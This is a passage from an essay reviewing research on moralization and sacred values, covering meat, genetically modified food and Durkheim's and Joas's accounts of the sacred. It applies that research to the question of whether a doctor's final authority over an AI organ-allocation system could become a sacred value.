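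In the field study, Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka surveyed American voters about six weeks before the 2012 presidential election and again about two weeks before it. People who were initially enthusiastic about their own candidate or hostile to his opponent held stronger moral convictions about the two men a month later. Emotions predicted changes in moral conviction more reliably than beliefs about the harm a candidate would do. People who started with strong moral convictions also later saw more harm in the candidate they opposed, as critics of the harm account would expect.

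These results conflict with the harm account less than the subtitle suggests. A picture of an aborted fetus is disgusting, but many people would also see a victim in it. The experiments did not vary the disgust and the victim separately, so the conclusion that disgust caused the moralization depends on participants' own reports of what they felt and thought. Schein and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but they also relied on statistical analysis of ratings, so the same doubt applies. Pratt and colleagues' festival experiment is stronger on this point because it varied harm and disgust independently.

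Skitka and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the findings by distinguishing moral recognition, in which someone becomes aware that an issue has a moral side, from moral amplification, in which a weak moral attitude becomes stronger. Only 31 per cent of Americans say that abortion is not a moral issue, so most participants in the picture experiments already saw it as a moral issue. Fewer people seem to see meat that way, since only about 2 to 6 per cent of Americans call themselves vegetarian. The studies of meat and smoking found a role for harm, while those of abortion and presidential candidates did not. Skitka and colleagues therefore propose that a vivid shock can amplify an existing moral attitude, but that people who regard something as a mere preference usually need arguments about harm and time to think before they see it as a moral issue.

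The proposal explains a good deal, including why one paragraph about traffic deaths barely changed opinions on sleep aids. It fits the festival experiment less well. Many people already see going out while contagious as a moral matter, so disgust should have been most likely to have an effect there, but it had none.

### Meat, week by week

If recognition takes time, researchers need to follow people for longer than a single session, as Feinberg and colleagues did in three studies. The first followed students on an introductory psychology course at the University of Toronto whose professor often discussed animal welfare. Psychology students had to take the course, and it was not advertised as being about animals, so few would have chosen it out of interest in animal welfare. The professor described cruel animal experiments, presented research suggesting that animals people eat have sophisticated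 minds, and set an essay on whether humans should eat meat.

For the other two studies, the researchers created their own short course. Over about a month, American meat-eaters answered four questionnaires. In three sessions between the questionnaires, they watched videos about the suffering of animals raised for food. The second of these two studies included only frequent meat-eaters who had said eating meat was "not at all" immoral. In all three studies, the researchers then grouped participants by how their answers had changed.

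| Study | People sorted | Moralized meat more | Moralized meat less |
|---|---|---|---|
| University course | 135 students | 48 (36%) | No such group |
| First video course | 239 meat-eaters | 57 (24%) | 136 (57%) |
| Second video course | 350 frequent meat-eaters who saw nothing immoral in it | 46 (13%) | 136, as published |

The published group sizes for the second video course add up to 288, not 350, so the percentages for that course are uncertain. Another 40 of the students already saw meat as a moral issue when term began.

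Most people who watched the videos did not moralize meat, and in both video studies more people moved away from the moral view than towards it, though by much less. Feinberg and colleagues call the movement away reactance, the tendency to do the opposite when someone seems to be pushing. In the first video course, those who moralized more rose by 0.41 of a point on a five-point scale from one questionnaire to the next, while those who moralized less fell by only 0.05.

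The scores of the people who changed rose by about the same amount each time, with no sign of a sudden jump after a single video. After the second video course, they rated their willingness to donate to groups that oppose killing animals for meat at 3.20 out of 5, compared with 1.47 among those who had moved the other way. The researchers did not check what anyone actually ate or gave.

### How recognition and emotion work together

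Feinberg and colleagues call their explanation the push–pull model. An evocative video or conversation, for example, pushes a person towards a moral view by making her feel and think, while her habits and pleasures pull her back. She settles somewhere in between until the next reminder restarts the process from there.

The push has two parts, emotion and the moral piggybacking that Rozin described. A man who recognizes that eating bacon conflicts with a principle he already holds may feel guilty. The guilt makes the conflict harder to forget, and each time he thinks about the principle he feels guilty again. In all three studies, emotion and piggybacking independently predicted moralization, and each also seemed to work partly by increasing the other. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that they may form a feedback loop.

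Harm also plays a part in this loop. In the second video course, people who believed more strongly that farm animals suffer were more likely to moralize meat. When the researchers controlled for emotion and piggybacking, this belief no longer predicted moralization. It seems to have worked through them, by making people feel guilty or ashamed and by reminding them of principles they already held. If this is right, the harm account and the emotional account describe successive steps of one process, and a researcher who measures only one step will tend to think it is the important one.

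The meat studies provide little evidence about disgust in particular. Participants rated their guilt, shame, disgust, anger, outrage and sadness about eating meat, but the six ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them. Another weakness is that the researchers measured piggybacking by asking how far the material led participants to think about their own morality and values, which is close to asking whether they saw a moral issue. Feinberg and colleagues reply that the two measures correlated only moderately, between 0.37 and 0.43 when first taken, so participants evidently did not treat them as the same question.

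Before the second video course, participants rated how central traits such as kindness and generosity were to their idea of themselves. Each extra point on the five-point scale nearly tripled a person's odds of coming to moralize meat. People who based their morality on preventing harm were also more likely to moralize it, but political ideology made no difference.

### What holds moralization back

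Enjoying meat was the clearest obstacle to moralizing it. In all three studies, people who found meat tastier moralized it less, and those who came to find it less tasty during the study moralized it more. Rozin's moral vegetarians still liked the taste, but they had already changed their minds, so the pleasure of eating meat may still keep many other people from becoming moral vegetarians.

Someone uneasy about eating meat can also argue himself out of a moral view by deciding that cows hardly suffer, that he has no real choice, or that humans have always eaten meat. Feinberg and colleagues expected such beliefs, along with the social awkwardness of refusing meat, to hold moralization back. Only the belief that eating meat is natural did so, and only weakly. People who felt more social pressure to eat meat, or thought it more necessary for survival, were somewhat more likely to moralize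 it. The researchers suggest that some of these beliefs may be excuses people adopt after they begin to feel they are doing wrong. If so, a person who starts giving many reasons for eating meat may be closer to giving it up than one who has never thought about it.

Skitka and colleagues expect the obstacles to depend on how a person first sees the issue. Pleasure and habit should matter most when someone treats it as a preference. When people hold a view because their group does, loyalty and the pressure to conform should matter more, and trying to persuade them is more likely to give them a moral conviction on the opposite side.

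### Judgements at one moment and change over time

Rhee, Schein and Bastian (2019), in *The what, how, and why of moralization*, describe research on moralization as highly fragmented. One reason is that the word covers two kinds of change, since an issue can become moral for the first time or move "from lesser to greater moral significance". Many studies measure neither, including the surveys of smokers and Schein and colleagues' three studies, which show only what correlates with a moral judgement at one moment. The festival and abortion experiments are better evidence of causes because they randomly assigned what participants read or saw, but they measured only immediate responses.

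The election study and Feinberg and colleagues' work show the same people changing over weeks, with emotions preceding some of the changes. But neither establishes that the emotions caused those changes, because nobody randomly assigned voters to feel hostile, and the meat studies had no comparison group that watched a month of videos about something else. Participants could also guess what the videos were for, although Feinberg and colleagues point out that people trying to please them would hardly have moralized meat less, as some did. Many participants also dropped out. Of the 912 people invited to continue with the second video course, 350 finished it. In 2025, Pratt and colleagues wrote that very few studies had followed moralization over time.

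The best-supported causal claim is that telling people a practice endangers others makes them treat it as more of a moral matter. The effect is large when they already have some moral view of the practice and seems to be small when they have none. Disgust from an unrelated source has little or no effect. Disgust at the practice itself probably strengthens existing moral convictions, at least about abortion, so it is too early to dismiss it as a by-product. But none of these experiments shows disgust turning a neutral practice into a moral one. The most likely sequence for that change is the one in the meat studies, where people see harm, connect it with a principle they hold, and feel guilty or angry about it.

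How long the change lasts is unknown. Feinberg and colleagues speculate that people may reach a threshold after which they rarely revert and no longer need the emotion, because the wrongness of the act has become as plain to them as the fact that New York is in the United States. Their studies were too short to test this. The longest lasted one university term, while American attitudes to smoking took decades to change.

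## What separates a sacred value from a strong opinion

Studies of moralization mostly measure how wrong people think a practice is. Someone can score at the top of such a scale and still be willing to compromise in exchange for something else. For example, a woman may find factory farming appalling, yet accept it for another year if closing the farms tomorrow would leave poor families short of food. To find out whether she holds a value sacred, researchers have to ask what she would accept in exchange for compromising it and observe how she reacts to the question.

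### Two definitions

In Tetlock's account, a sacred value is one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance". Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) give human life, health, nature, love and honour as examples in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*. The community may never say that it treats a value this way, and people can treat something as beyond price for generations without noticing until somebody proposes a price for it.

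In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca define a protected value as one that resists trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They propose that such values come from deontological rules, which tell people what they may or may not do regardless of the consequences. Someone who holds a protected value cares about her own part in a transaction as well as its results. If she has a rule against felling old forest, she may refuse to fell one acre even to save ten elsewhere, whereas someone who simply wanted as much forest as possible would accept the trade.

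The two definitions pick out much the same values, but a rule about actions can miss changes that happen through inaction. According to Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), who used Baron and Spranca's measures to study attitudes to genetically modified food, people with absolute values are more prone to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act. A hospital board that voted to hand decisions to machines would break a rule against doing so, but doctors who gradually stopped refusing the program's proposals might not, because none of them would have acted to hand the decisions over.

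Taking the word "infinite" literally also causes trouble. According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, a person who would refuse an exchange however good the offer acts as if the value had infinite utility, and they doubt that this idea is coherent. Suppose a father gives his daughter's life infinite worth. Even a tiny chance of saving it, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so he ought to spend everything he has on the smallest reduction in any risk to her. In practice, he accepts small risks, such as driving her to football practice, but still won't discuss selling her. A theory of sacred values has to explain both behaviors.

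### Five tests

The most direct test of a sacred value is whether someone would refuse to trade it for anything. Baron and Spranca ask people whether a practice should be prohibited however great its benefits and however small its risks. Those who say yes are insensitive to consequences, at least by their own account. But Fiske and Tetlock describe two reasons for refusing a comparison, and only the second involves a sacred value. A man may refuse to say how many sunsets he would give up to keep a tooth because he has no idea how to work it out, but he refuses to put a price on a friendship because doing so would damage it. Most people have never had to weigh a doctor's final say against anything else, so some of them would probably refuse because they don't know how to make the comparison.

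Another test is indifference to quantity, the view that allowing a little of something is as wrong as allowing twice as much. The evidence that sacred values work this way is thin. In *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), Ritov and Baron found only a weak tendency for people with protected values to disregard the number of acts. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two ways of measuring people's preferences. One reproduced the earlier finding that people with protected values are less sensitive to quantity, but the overall results cast doubt on important properties that psychologists had attributed to such values.

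Researchers also ask people whether a practice would be wrong in a country where everybody accepted it. This question separates moral views from conventions, but it is less useful for separating sacred values from moral convictions, because people tend to see both as universal.

Outrage at the mere proposal of a trade-off is more distinctive. Fiske and Tetlock explain it as a reaction to trade-offs that cross from one kind of relationship to another. They think people organize social life in four ways: they share things, rank one another by authority, keep things even, or buy and sell at a price. Comparisons within one of these are usually easy, but comparisons between them can offend people, most of all when someone puts a market price on what a community shares. The reverse bothers people less, and a shopkeeper who gives bread to a hungry customer may even seem kind.

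On this theory, the company that offers a hospital a new ward in return for the doctor's authority is trying to buy something that people do not normally sell. But the theory also suggests a way round the taboo. Fiske and Tetlock note that ranking by authority leaves open whether people are ranked by age, office or performance. If a hospital ranks its decision-makers by performance, a program that chooses better than the doctor outranks her, and someone who believes firmly in hierarchy could accept the change without feeling that the hospital had sold her authority.

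The last test is what Tetlock calls moral cleansing. He argues that people who have considered a taboo trade-off feel tainted, even if they rejected it, and want to do something that reaffirms the value. A board member who caught himself working out how many beds the new ward would hold might volunteer for the hospital's patient charity that weekend. The test has the advantage of relying on what people do, but people make amends for all kinds of lapses, so volunteering alone would not show that he held the doctor's authority sacred.

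### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

These tests all assume that the value is being traded for an ordinary good. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off when the value is sacred, and a tragic trade-off when one sacred value is traded against another. In a routine trade-off, such as accepting a longer commute for higher pay, neither side is sacred.

Tetlock had studied how people judge someone else who faces such a choice. Hanselmann and Tanner asked 84 students at the University of Zurich to make the choices themselves and analysed 83 of the questionnaires. Each student received one trade-off of each kind. In one taboo trade-off, the student was asked to imagine being president of a village that had suffered a severe flood and had to spend the budget on either flood protection or a facelift for the village square. The students used seven-point scales to rate how hard and how distressing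 they found each decision.

| Choice | Difficulty | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: flood protection | 1.83 | 2.58 |
| Taboo: safety at work | 2.85 | 3.98 |
| Taboo: both scenarios | 2.34 | 3.28 |
| Routine: a job offer | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Tragic: both scenarios | 5.25 | 4.75 |

Hanselmann and Tanner predicted that taboo trade-offs would be more upsetting than routine ones but easier to decide, because a sacred value settles the matter. The averages fit this prediction, but neither taboo scenario fits it well alone. The students found the flood decision easy, but it upset them less than the job offer did. The workplace safety decision upset them more than the job offer but was about as hard. The flood decision may have been easy simply because a village that has just flooded needs a dyke much more than new paving, and a choice is easy whenever one option is much better, whether or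 not a sacred value is involved.

The result for tragic trade-offs is much clearer. Students found them about twice as hard as either of the other kinds, and considerably more distressing. If people held a doctor's authority over transplants sacred, we should expect them to reject the trade-off involving the ward with little effort and to find the one involving the patients very hard.

### A survey question for the transplant case

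A survey could put the case to respondents in these words:

> A hospital uses an AI system to propose which patient should receive each donor organ. A doctor can refuse any proposal. The hospital is considering letting the system decide alone, which would save two more patients in every hundred. The company that makes the system has offered to pay for a new ward if the hospital agrees.

Respondents would then say whether they agree with each of several statements. The pattern of answers should differ between someone who merely prefers that a doctor decide, someone who holds a moral conviction that a doctor should, and someone who holds the doctor's authority sacred.

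| Statement | Preference | Moral conviction | Sacred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would rather the doctor kept the last word. | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Letting the system decide alone would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| The hospital should refuse even if the company paid for ten new wards. | Disagree | Probably agree | Agree |
| Letting the system decide alone for one patient is as wrong as doing so for a hundred. | Disagree | Probably disagree | Agree |
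| The board should not even discuss the offer of a ward. | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| The hospital should agree if this would save ten more patients in every hundred. | Agree | May agree | May agree, with great difficulty |

The table has two statements about benefits because Baron and Spranca's question about prohibiting something "no matter how great the benefits" would combine benefits to the ward with benefits to the patients. A respondent who would give way to save lives, but never for money, would have to say no and would be classed as having no sacred value. The description of the patients also matters. In one of Ritov and Baron's experiments, some people were more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent losses than to obtain gains, so "prevent two deaths" might bring more agreement than "save two more patients".

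The survey would also need a second hospital, where the program only advises and the doctor always decides, to distinguish opposition to AI in medicine from attachment to human authority.

### Genetically modified food

The main dispute about whether people mean it when they say "never" concerns genetically modified food. Opponents have resisted even golden rice, which scientists modified to supply a substance the body turns into vitamin A, a nutrient many people in poor countries lack. Scott and colleagues noticed that Americans had strong opinions on the subject but knew little about it. In a 2013 survey, 54 per cent said they knew very little or nothing at all about biotechnology. This would make sense if people's opposition came from an absolute moral rule, since someone who thinks a practice is intrinsically wrong doesn't need to know much about its effects.

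In the summer of 2013, Scott and colleagues surveyed Americans matched to the population by age, gender and income. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 859 respondents. Each agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The first was "I do not oppose this", and the second was that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits and risks. The other two tested whether people thought the amount of it mattered and whether they thought it was wrong everywhere.

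Scott and colleagues excluded 56 people who said they did not oppose genetic engineering but also said it should be prohibited regardless. Of the remaining 803 people, 515 (64 per cent) opposed it. Of these opponents, 366 (71 per cent) would prohibit it whatever the benefits and risks. The researchers called them absolutists. Respondents were fairly consistent, with 80 per cent giving the same answer to all three questions about absolute values.

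The absolutists were more disgusted than other opponents when they imagined someone eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk. Their disgust averaged 5.48 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters. Anger did not distinguish the two groups of opponents once the researchers accounted for disgust. When the researchers asked about fishing that kills dolphins, anger distinguished absolutists from other opponents, but disgust did not.

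The dolphin question also casts some doubt on the main result. Absolutists made up 77 per cent (568 of 733) of the people who opposed killing dolphins. That is close to the 71 per cent for genetic engineering, although the two practices have little in common. People may hold sacred values about both. But most people who dislike something may also agree with any strong statement against it, in which case their agreement shows little more than opposition.

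### The critics' case

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, argue that the survey found only "empty absolutism", in which people believe their judgement does not depend on harm although it does. They ask readers whether child prostitution should be prohibited however great the benefits. Almost everyone will say yes, but largely because they cannot imagine any benefits, and they oppose it entirely because it harms children. Similarly, an opponent of modified maize who believes it causes cancer may say it should be prohibited whatever the benefits because he can't take seriously the possibility that it is safe from that risk.

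Gray and Schein also reanalysed the original data. Among the absolutists, belief that genetically modified food is risky strongly predicted support for restricting it (with a coefficient of 0.56), while disgust hardly predicted it (0.08). By their calculation, perceived harm explained over thirty times as much of the variation as disgust did. Perceived risk even predicted the absolutists' views better than those of other opponents (0.41), which counts against the idea that absolutists ignore consequences.

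Scott, Inbar and Rozin replied that Gray and Schein had misunderstood what makes a value absolute. People who hold a value sacred are absolutists because they refuse to trade it for anything, and they may well also think that violating it does harm. The example of child prostitution fits that definition very well. They also disputed how Gray and Schein had analyzed the data. Disgust and perceived risk tend to go together, so some of the variation could be attributed to either, and Gray and Schein had attributed nearly all of it to risk. With a method that divides it between the two, risk explained about four times as much as disgust. Disgust was still the better predictor of which opponents were absolutists, as Gray and Schein had conceded.

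They also had an answer to the awkward coefficient. People with strong moral convictions tend to bring their factual beliefs into line with them, so an absolutist may come to believe that modified food is dangerous because he already thinks it wrong. We can't tell from a single survey whether the belief or the condemnation came first. The reply is right about the definition, but it does not address Gray and Schein's doubt about the survey question. If respondents can't imagine safe modified food, their answers do not show whether they would refuse it.

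Researchers also dispute the role of disgust. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, found the same link between disgust and absolutist opposition when they used a common measure of disgust. When they measured the feelings more finely, they found that the people who favoured absolute restrictions were those who tend to be creeped out by strange, slightly abnormal events, a reaction closer to fear. The difference could matter for AI, which people don't ingest but many find creepy.

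In the five studies of *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, Royzman and others tested the question used to identify absolutists. They concluded that most of the supposed absolutists had misunderstood it, could not give a valid answer to it, or both. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not validly answer it, the share of absolutists fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which genetically modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

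This is the strongest evidence against taking "never" literally, but screening out everyone who cannot or will not picture safe modified food may remove some real absolutists along with the confused respondents. Someone who holds a value sacred may refuse to imagine a world in which breaking it does good, just as a devout person may refuse to imagine a harmless blasphemy. The results from the clarified question and the imagined world are harder to dismiss, because people changed their answers once they understood what the researchers were asking.

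### Later surveys

Yoel Inbar, one of the original three psychologists, later moved some way towards the critics. In *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, Inbar and Waldhof (2022) asked 3,025 Germans about these crops. A large majority of opponents said that risks and benefits were irrelevant to their view, as did a substantial minority of supporters. But when asked further questions, the same people often gave answers inconsistent with banning or allowing the crops unconditionally. Inbar and Waldhof concluded that such statements express a strong moral belief and that we should not read them as literal policy.

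It is hard to believe that many supporters of engineered maize consider planting it sacred, something that should go ahead whatever it does to the countryside. Some of them probably meant only that they were firmly in favour.

*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports surveys of nationally representative samples in the United States, Germany and France, with 1,599 respondents in all. Most opponents in each country were consequence-insensitive. These appear to be the same surveys presented in the 2019 conference slides *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), since the figures match, allowing for rounding. The slides also give the shares of all respondents.

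| Country | Do not oppose it | Oppose it, but not regardless of consequences | Oppose it regardless of consequences | Consequence-insensitive share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

Many of the 85 per cent of the French who gave this answer seem more likely to have been expressing firm disapproval than a sacred value. Otherwise, a sacred value about plant genes would be among the most widely shared in the country. Still, the answer was informative, because consequence-insensitive opponents were more likely than other opponents to say that the amount made no difference and that the practice would be wrong everywhere. They also cared more about the issue, were less willing to eat the food, supported more restrictions and were more willing to campaign against it.

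The researchers also added two statements about money. *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025) quotes one of them as "I am offended by the idea of putting a monetary price on allowing this". This is closer to Tetlock's idea of a sacred value, because respondents react to the offer of money and don't have to guess about a world in which the food is safe. Someone who misreads the question about benefits and risks can still know whether such an offer would offend her.

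*Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) reports a representative study of Germans in which opponents of genetically engineered food were more absolutist than supporters and less likely to judge by outcomes. Opponents were also more willing to donate to keep the food out than supporters were to get it admitted. This suggests that the opponents' answers reflected more than a habit of agreeing with strong statements, although being willing to pay for a cause does not make it sacred.

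### Which arguments change an absolutist's mind

Argument can change the minds of some professed absolutists, as it did in an experiment reported in slides from 2019. The slides give four percentages, one for each kind of counterargument. The largest, 31 per cent, is almost certainly for the moral counterargument, since the talk's full title says that opposition "Responds Specifically to Moral Countering". The others are 9, 18 and 15 per cent, for arguments about playing God, naturalness and safety, probably in that order.

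The slides do not include the wording of the arguments or the number of people who read each one, so the differences among the three smaller figures mean little. They also don't show whether those who changed their minds came to support genetic engineering or only stopped wanting to ban it unconditionally. But the general result is plausible. Reassurance about safety should do little to persuade someone whose objection doesn't depend on safety. A moral argument, for instance that golden rice could save children's sight, gives that person an equally serious moral concern to weigh against the objection. In Tetlock's terms, it turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one, and people do sometimes compromise in tragic trade-offs.

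A campaign against giving doctors the final say could work the same way. People might firmly refuse if a health ministry promised savings, but the ministry might then win over nearly a third of them by showing them the patients who had died because a doctor overruled the AI program.

### What an answer of "never" is worth

A respondent who says "never" is telling the researcher that she regards the practice as a moral matter and feels strongly about it. Surveys that Inbar and colleagues published in 2025 support this reading, because people who gave that answer differed from other opponents in ways we would expect of people with moral convictions. But the answer is poor evidence of what she would do if the benefits were real and somebody explained them to her. It also doesn't show that her view is independent of her beliefs about harm, and we can't infer how many people hold a sacred value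 from a large number of such answers.

A better survey of the transplant case would randomly divide respondents into two groups and tell only one about the offer of a ward. Hearing about the ward should make people who merely prefer a doctor more willing to let the system decide, but it should hardly change the views of people with a moral conviction. If the group that heard about the ward was more opposed to letting the system decide than the other group, this would be the backfire effect that Ginges and colleagues found among Palestinians and Israelis. Respondents would not have to predict their own reactions, explain their reasoning or imagine an improbable world.

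Even this survey would measure only individuals' views, while Tetlock's definition concerns a community. Suppose nine in ten people privately refused the ward but thought no less of a board member who wanted a week to consider it. They would have strong opinions about the doctor's authority, and the board could keep discussing it every year.

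## How communities make things sacred, and how sacredness is lost

Durkheim tried to explain how a community comes to share a refusal of this kind. In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), he argued that people make things sacred together, mostly by gathering, and that they must keep gathering to keep those things sacred. He drew his evidence from Aboriginal Australian clans because he expected the simplest religions to show most clearly what all religions have in common.

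### Set apart and forbidden

For Durkheim, prohibitions mark a thing as sacred by keeping everything else, which he called profane, away from it. High rank does not make something sacred. A soldier obeys his general and a miser lives for his gold, but Durkheim thought either attitude was religious only figuratively. Almost anything can be sacred, including a rock, a piece of wood or a phrase that only certain people may say.

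Durkheim also made community part of his definition of religion. A magician, by contrast, has only customers, who may all believe in his powers without meeting or feeling any bond with one another. If nine in ten people privately refused to trade a doctor's authority for a ward, but expected nothing of each other, they would be more like those customers than like a congregation.

The clans in Durkheim's sources spent part of the year hunting and gathering in small groups, then assembled for days or months to hold ceremonies. At one ceremony of the Warramunga people, men sang through the night around a mound of wet sand that bore the design of a sacred snake, and at dawn they tore the mound apart with boomerangs, lances and clubs. Durkheim called the shared excitement of such gatherings effervescence. Each person's cries excite the others, whose response excites him further, until he feels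 that an outside power has taken hold of him.

Durkheim thought this power was real but came from the group. Since a group is hard to picture, people attach the feeling to something simple they can see, such as the animal or plant on the clan's emblem. In the same way, a soldier may die to recover a flag even though losing it would not decide the war.

On this account, people give a thing its sacredness, and the thing itself doesn't need any special quality to merit it. A scrap of the flag is as sacred as the whole flag if it evokes the same feeling. Sacredness also spreads by contact and resemblance, which Durkheim called contagion. A bird that lands on an ancestor's tree becomes untouchable too, and a young man who loses a tooth in his initiation may not eat animals with prominent teeth. Communities need strict prohibitions partly because sacredness spreads so easily.

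The feeling fades when the crowd goes home. Emblems keep some of it alive between meetings, and the next rite restores it.

### Three objections to the theory

Durkheim never went to Australia, and he read other people's reports with strong assumptions about what he would find. In Oregon State University's annotated translation, *Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (2019), he describes "primitive" peoples as so uniform that everything is common to everyone. According to a note there, readers can take issue with how he and his contemporaries characterized the non-European world. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard pointed out that many hunter-gatherers have neither clans nor totems, so the Australian case may not be the simplest form of religion.

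These criticisms weaken Durkheim's claim to have found the origin of religion more than his account of how groups make things sacred, because he also found that process in modern Europe. The theory still has defenders, including the anthropologist van Binsbergen, who argued for it in a 2018 book.

Other critics doubt that people divide the world as sharply as Durkheim believed. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande of central Africa made offerings at shrines in their courtyards and leaned their spears against the shrines between ceremonies. Durkheim accepted that some sacred things inspire little awe, and that a worshipper may beat an idol that has disappointed him, but he also called the division between sacred and profane absolute. These claims are hard to reconcile. A weaker version of the theory would still allow human final authority to be sacred. Doctors could treat having the final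 say as a routine part of the job, provided that people united to defend it when someone tried to buy it.

The circularity objection is more serious. The clans assembled to hold a ceremony, so something was presumably sacred to them before the crowd became excited. Evans-Pritchard concluded that the rites produce the excitement, not the other way round.

Durkheim's best reply is the example of the French Revolution. Within a few years, he wrote, public enthusiasm turned secular things such as the Fatherland, Liberty and Reason into sacred ones, with their own dogmas, altars and feasts. No earlier cult of Reason had brought the crowds together. But the revolutionaries had grown up with Catholic altars and feasts, so they already had a model. The new religion also died when the enthusiasm faded. Gatherings seem better at strengthening a value that people already hold than at creating one.

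### The person becomes sacred

Durkheim had already applied some of these ideas to politics in an 1898 essay, which *Durkheim's 'Individualism and the Intellectuals'* (Lukes, 1969) presents in English with an introduction. France was then divided over Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army officer whom a military court had wrongly convicted of treason. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière accused the intellectuals who defended Dreyfus of an individualism that threatened the army and the social order. Durkheim, who was also Jewish and actively supported Dreyfus, replied that individualism was the only faith the French still had in common.

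He meant respect for the humanity that each person shares with everyone else, not the pursuit of self-interest, which he despised. He wrote that modern people treat the human person as sacred in almost the ritual sense, and that an attack on someone's life, liberty or honour horrifies them the way the desecration of an idol horrifies a believer. Someone who holds the person sacred cannot agree to suspend one man's rights, whatever reasons the state gives, whereas a utilitarian can if the interest of the greatest number requires it.

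Durkheim explained the change by the growth of societies and the division of labour. As people spread over larger territories and specialize in their work, they share fewer customs and beliefs. Eventually they have only their humanity in common, so only that can be the object of a shared faith. He also thought that a religion loses its hold if it tolerates sacrilege. He therefore believed that an injustice to one officer endangered the whole country, because leaving it unpunished would weaken the last sentiment that held the French together.

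Brunetière had mocked scholars who thought they knew better than generals and judges. Durkheim answered that people keep their independence when they follow a more competent opinion, as long as they have reasons to trust it. But he thought people need no expertise to know whether a court may condemn a man without hearing his defence, and that anyone who defers to authority on such a question neglects a duty. His answer bears on when a person may defer to a machine.

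By this standard, a doctor may accept a program's estimate of how long a transplanted liver will last. But good estimates alone are not reason enough to let the program decide whether a young patient should come before an old one, which is a question for everyone's judgement. In practice, a single recommendation often answers both questions, so she would first have to separate them.

### Joas's history of human rights

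Durkheim says little in his essay about how the person became sacred. The German sociologist Hans Joas addresses that question in *The Sacredness of the Person*, published in English in 2013. Genealogies of Modernity's *The Sacredness of the Person* (2021) contrasts his account with two others. The historian Samuel Moyn traces modern human rights to conservative Christian ideas of social order, while the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attributes them to liberal Enlightenment thought. Joas argues that human rights express a long change in which people came to see every human being as sacred and wrote this into law.

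Joas finds early signs of the change in punishment. According to Madsen and Verschraegen's *Toward a New Sociology of Human Rights*, he reads the abolition of torture in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as evidence that people had begun to regard even a criminal's body as inviolable. The philosopher Michel Foucault had seen the same reforms as a subtler form of control, but Joas thinks they brought criminals into the category of human beings. He extends this argument to the asylum, which he calls a first, inconsistent step towards including the mad. That seems generous to the asylums, since their inmates might have seen them as a form of control.

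Joas believes that experiences of violence and humiliation commit people to universal values more than rational argument does. But most atrocities produce no such commitment. The crimes of Stalinism, for example, did not lead to progress in human rights. Joas draws on the campaign against slavery to derive three conditions under which suffering can change a society's values.

Campaigners first need a moral tradition that they can turn against the practice. Christianity already taught concern for "the least of my brothers", although Christians had owned slaves for centuries. Social conditions also have to make people feel responsible for distant suffering. Joas follows the historian Thomas Haskell, who argued that people learned through worldwide trade to notice the remote effects of their actions. Finally, campaigners need a network and a public that extend beyond one country.

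The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 shows how people can hold the same value sacred for different reasons. Joas describes its drafting as value generalization, the sociologist Talcott Parsons's term for how people with different beliefs come to agree on a more abstract value. The drafters came from several religious and political traditions and deliberately left aside philosophical justification. A rule about human authority over AI might spread in the same way, with a Catholic, a trade unionist and a libertarian each supporting it for reasons the other two reject.

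Joas's critics think he understates the role of both argument and law. *Review of Hans Joas, The Sacredness of the Person*, from the ELCA, an American Lutheran church, quotes his claim that we cannot clearly separate the origin of values from their validity. Chernilo (2015), in *The sacredness of the person*, calls this defeatism about whether reason can justify values. He objects that Joas relies instead on religious ideas, such as life as a gift, which some readers find obvious and others cannot accept. He also thinks Joas neglects natural law, the tradition of deriving universal rights from human nature, although the American and French revolutionaries understood their politics in its terms. If Chernilo is right, reasoned argument may have done more to make the person sacred than Joas allows.

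Madsen and Verschraegen mainly criticize Joas for never explaining how a moral commitment becomes an enforceable right. The campaign against slavery did little to secure equal rights for the people it freed. Black Americans lived under segregation laws until the civil rights movement of the 1960s broke them. Madsen and Verschraegen argue that rights become real only when judges, police officers and officials change their daily routines.

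The philosopher Giorgio Agamben has a much darker idea of the sacred. In archaic Roman law, a man declared *sacer* lost the law's protection, and anyone could kill him without punishment. Agamben concludes that the state's power to decide whose life counts underlies the sacredness of life. His reading of one Roman formula can hardly explain the whole history of human rights, but it does show that being set apart doesn't always protect a person.

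The complaint about law matters most for human final authority over AI, because a country could sincerely regard the doctor's final say as sacred and still give her only forty seconds for each decision.

### Kings, voters and jurors

Human final authority is an arrangement about who decides, unlike a flag or a person, but Durkheim gives some reason to think that people can hold such an arrangement sacred. He observed that even those who want to examine everything freely tend to put the principle of free examination beyond discussion, and that principle concerns who may judge. People have also held larger arrangements of this kind sacred, such as kingship, elections and jury trial.

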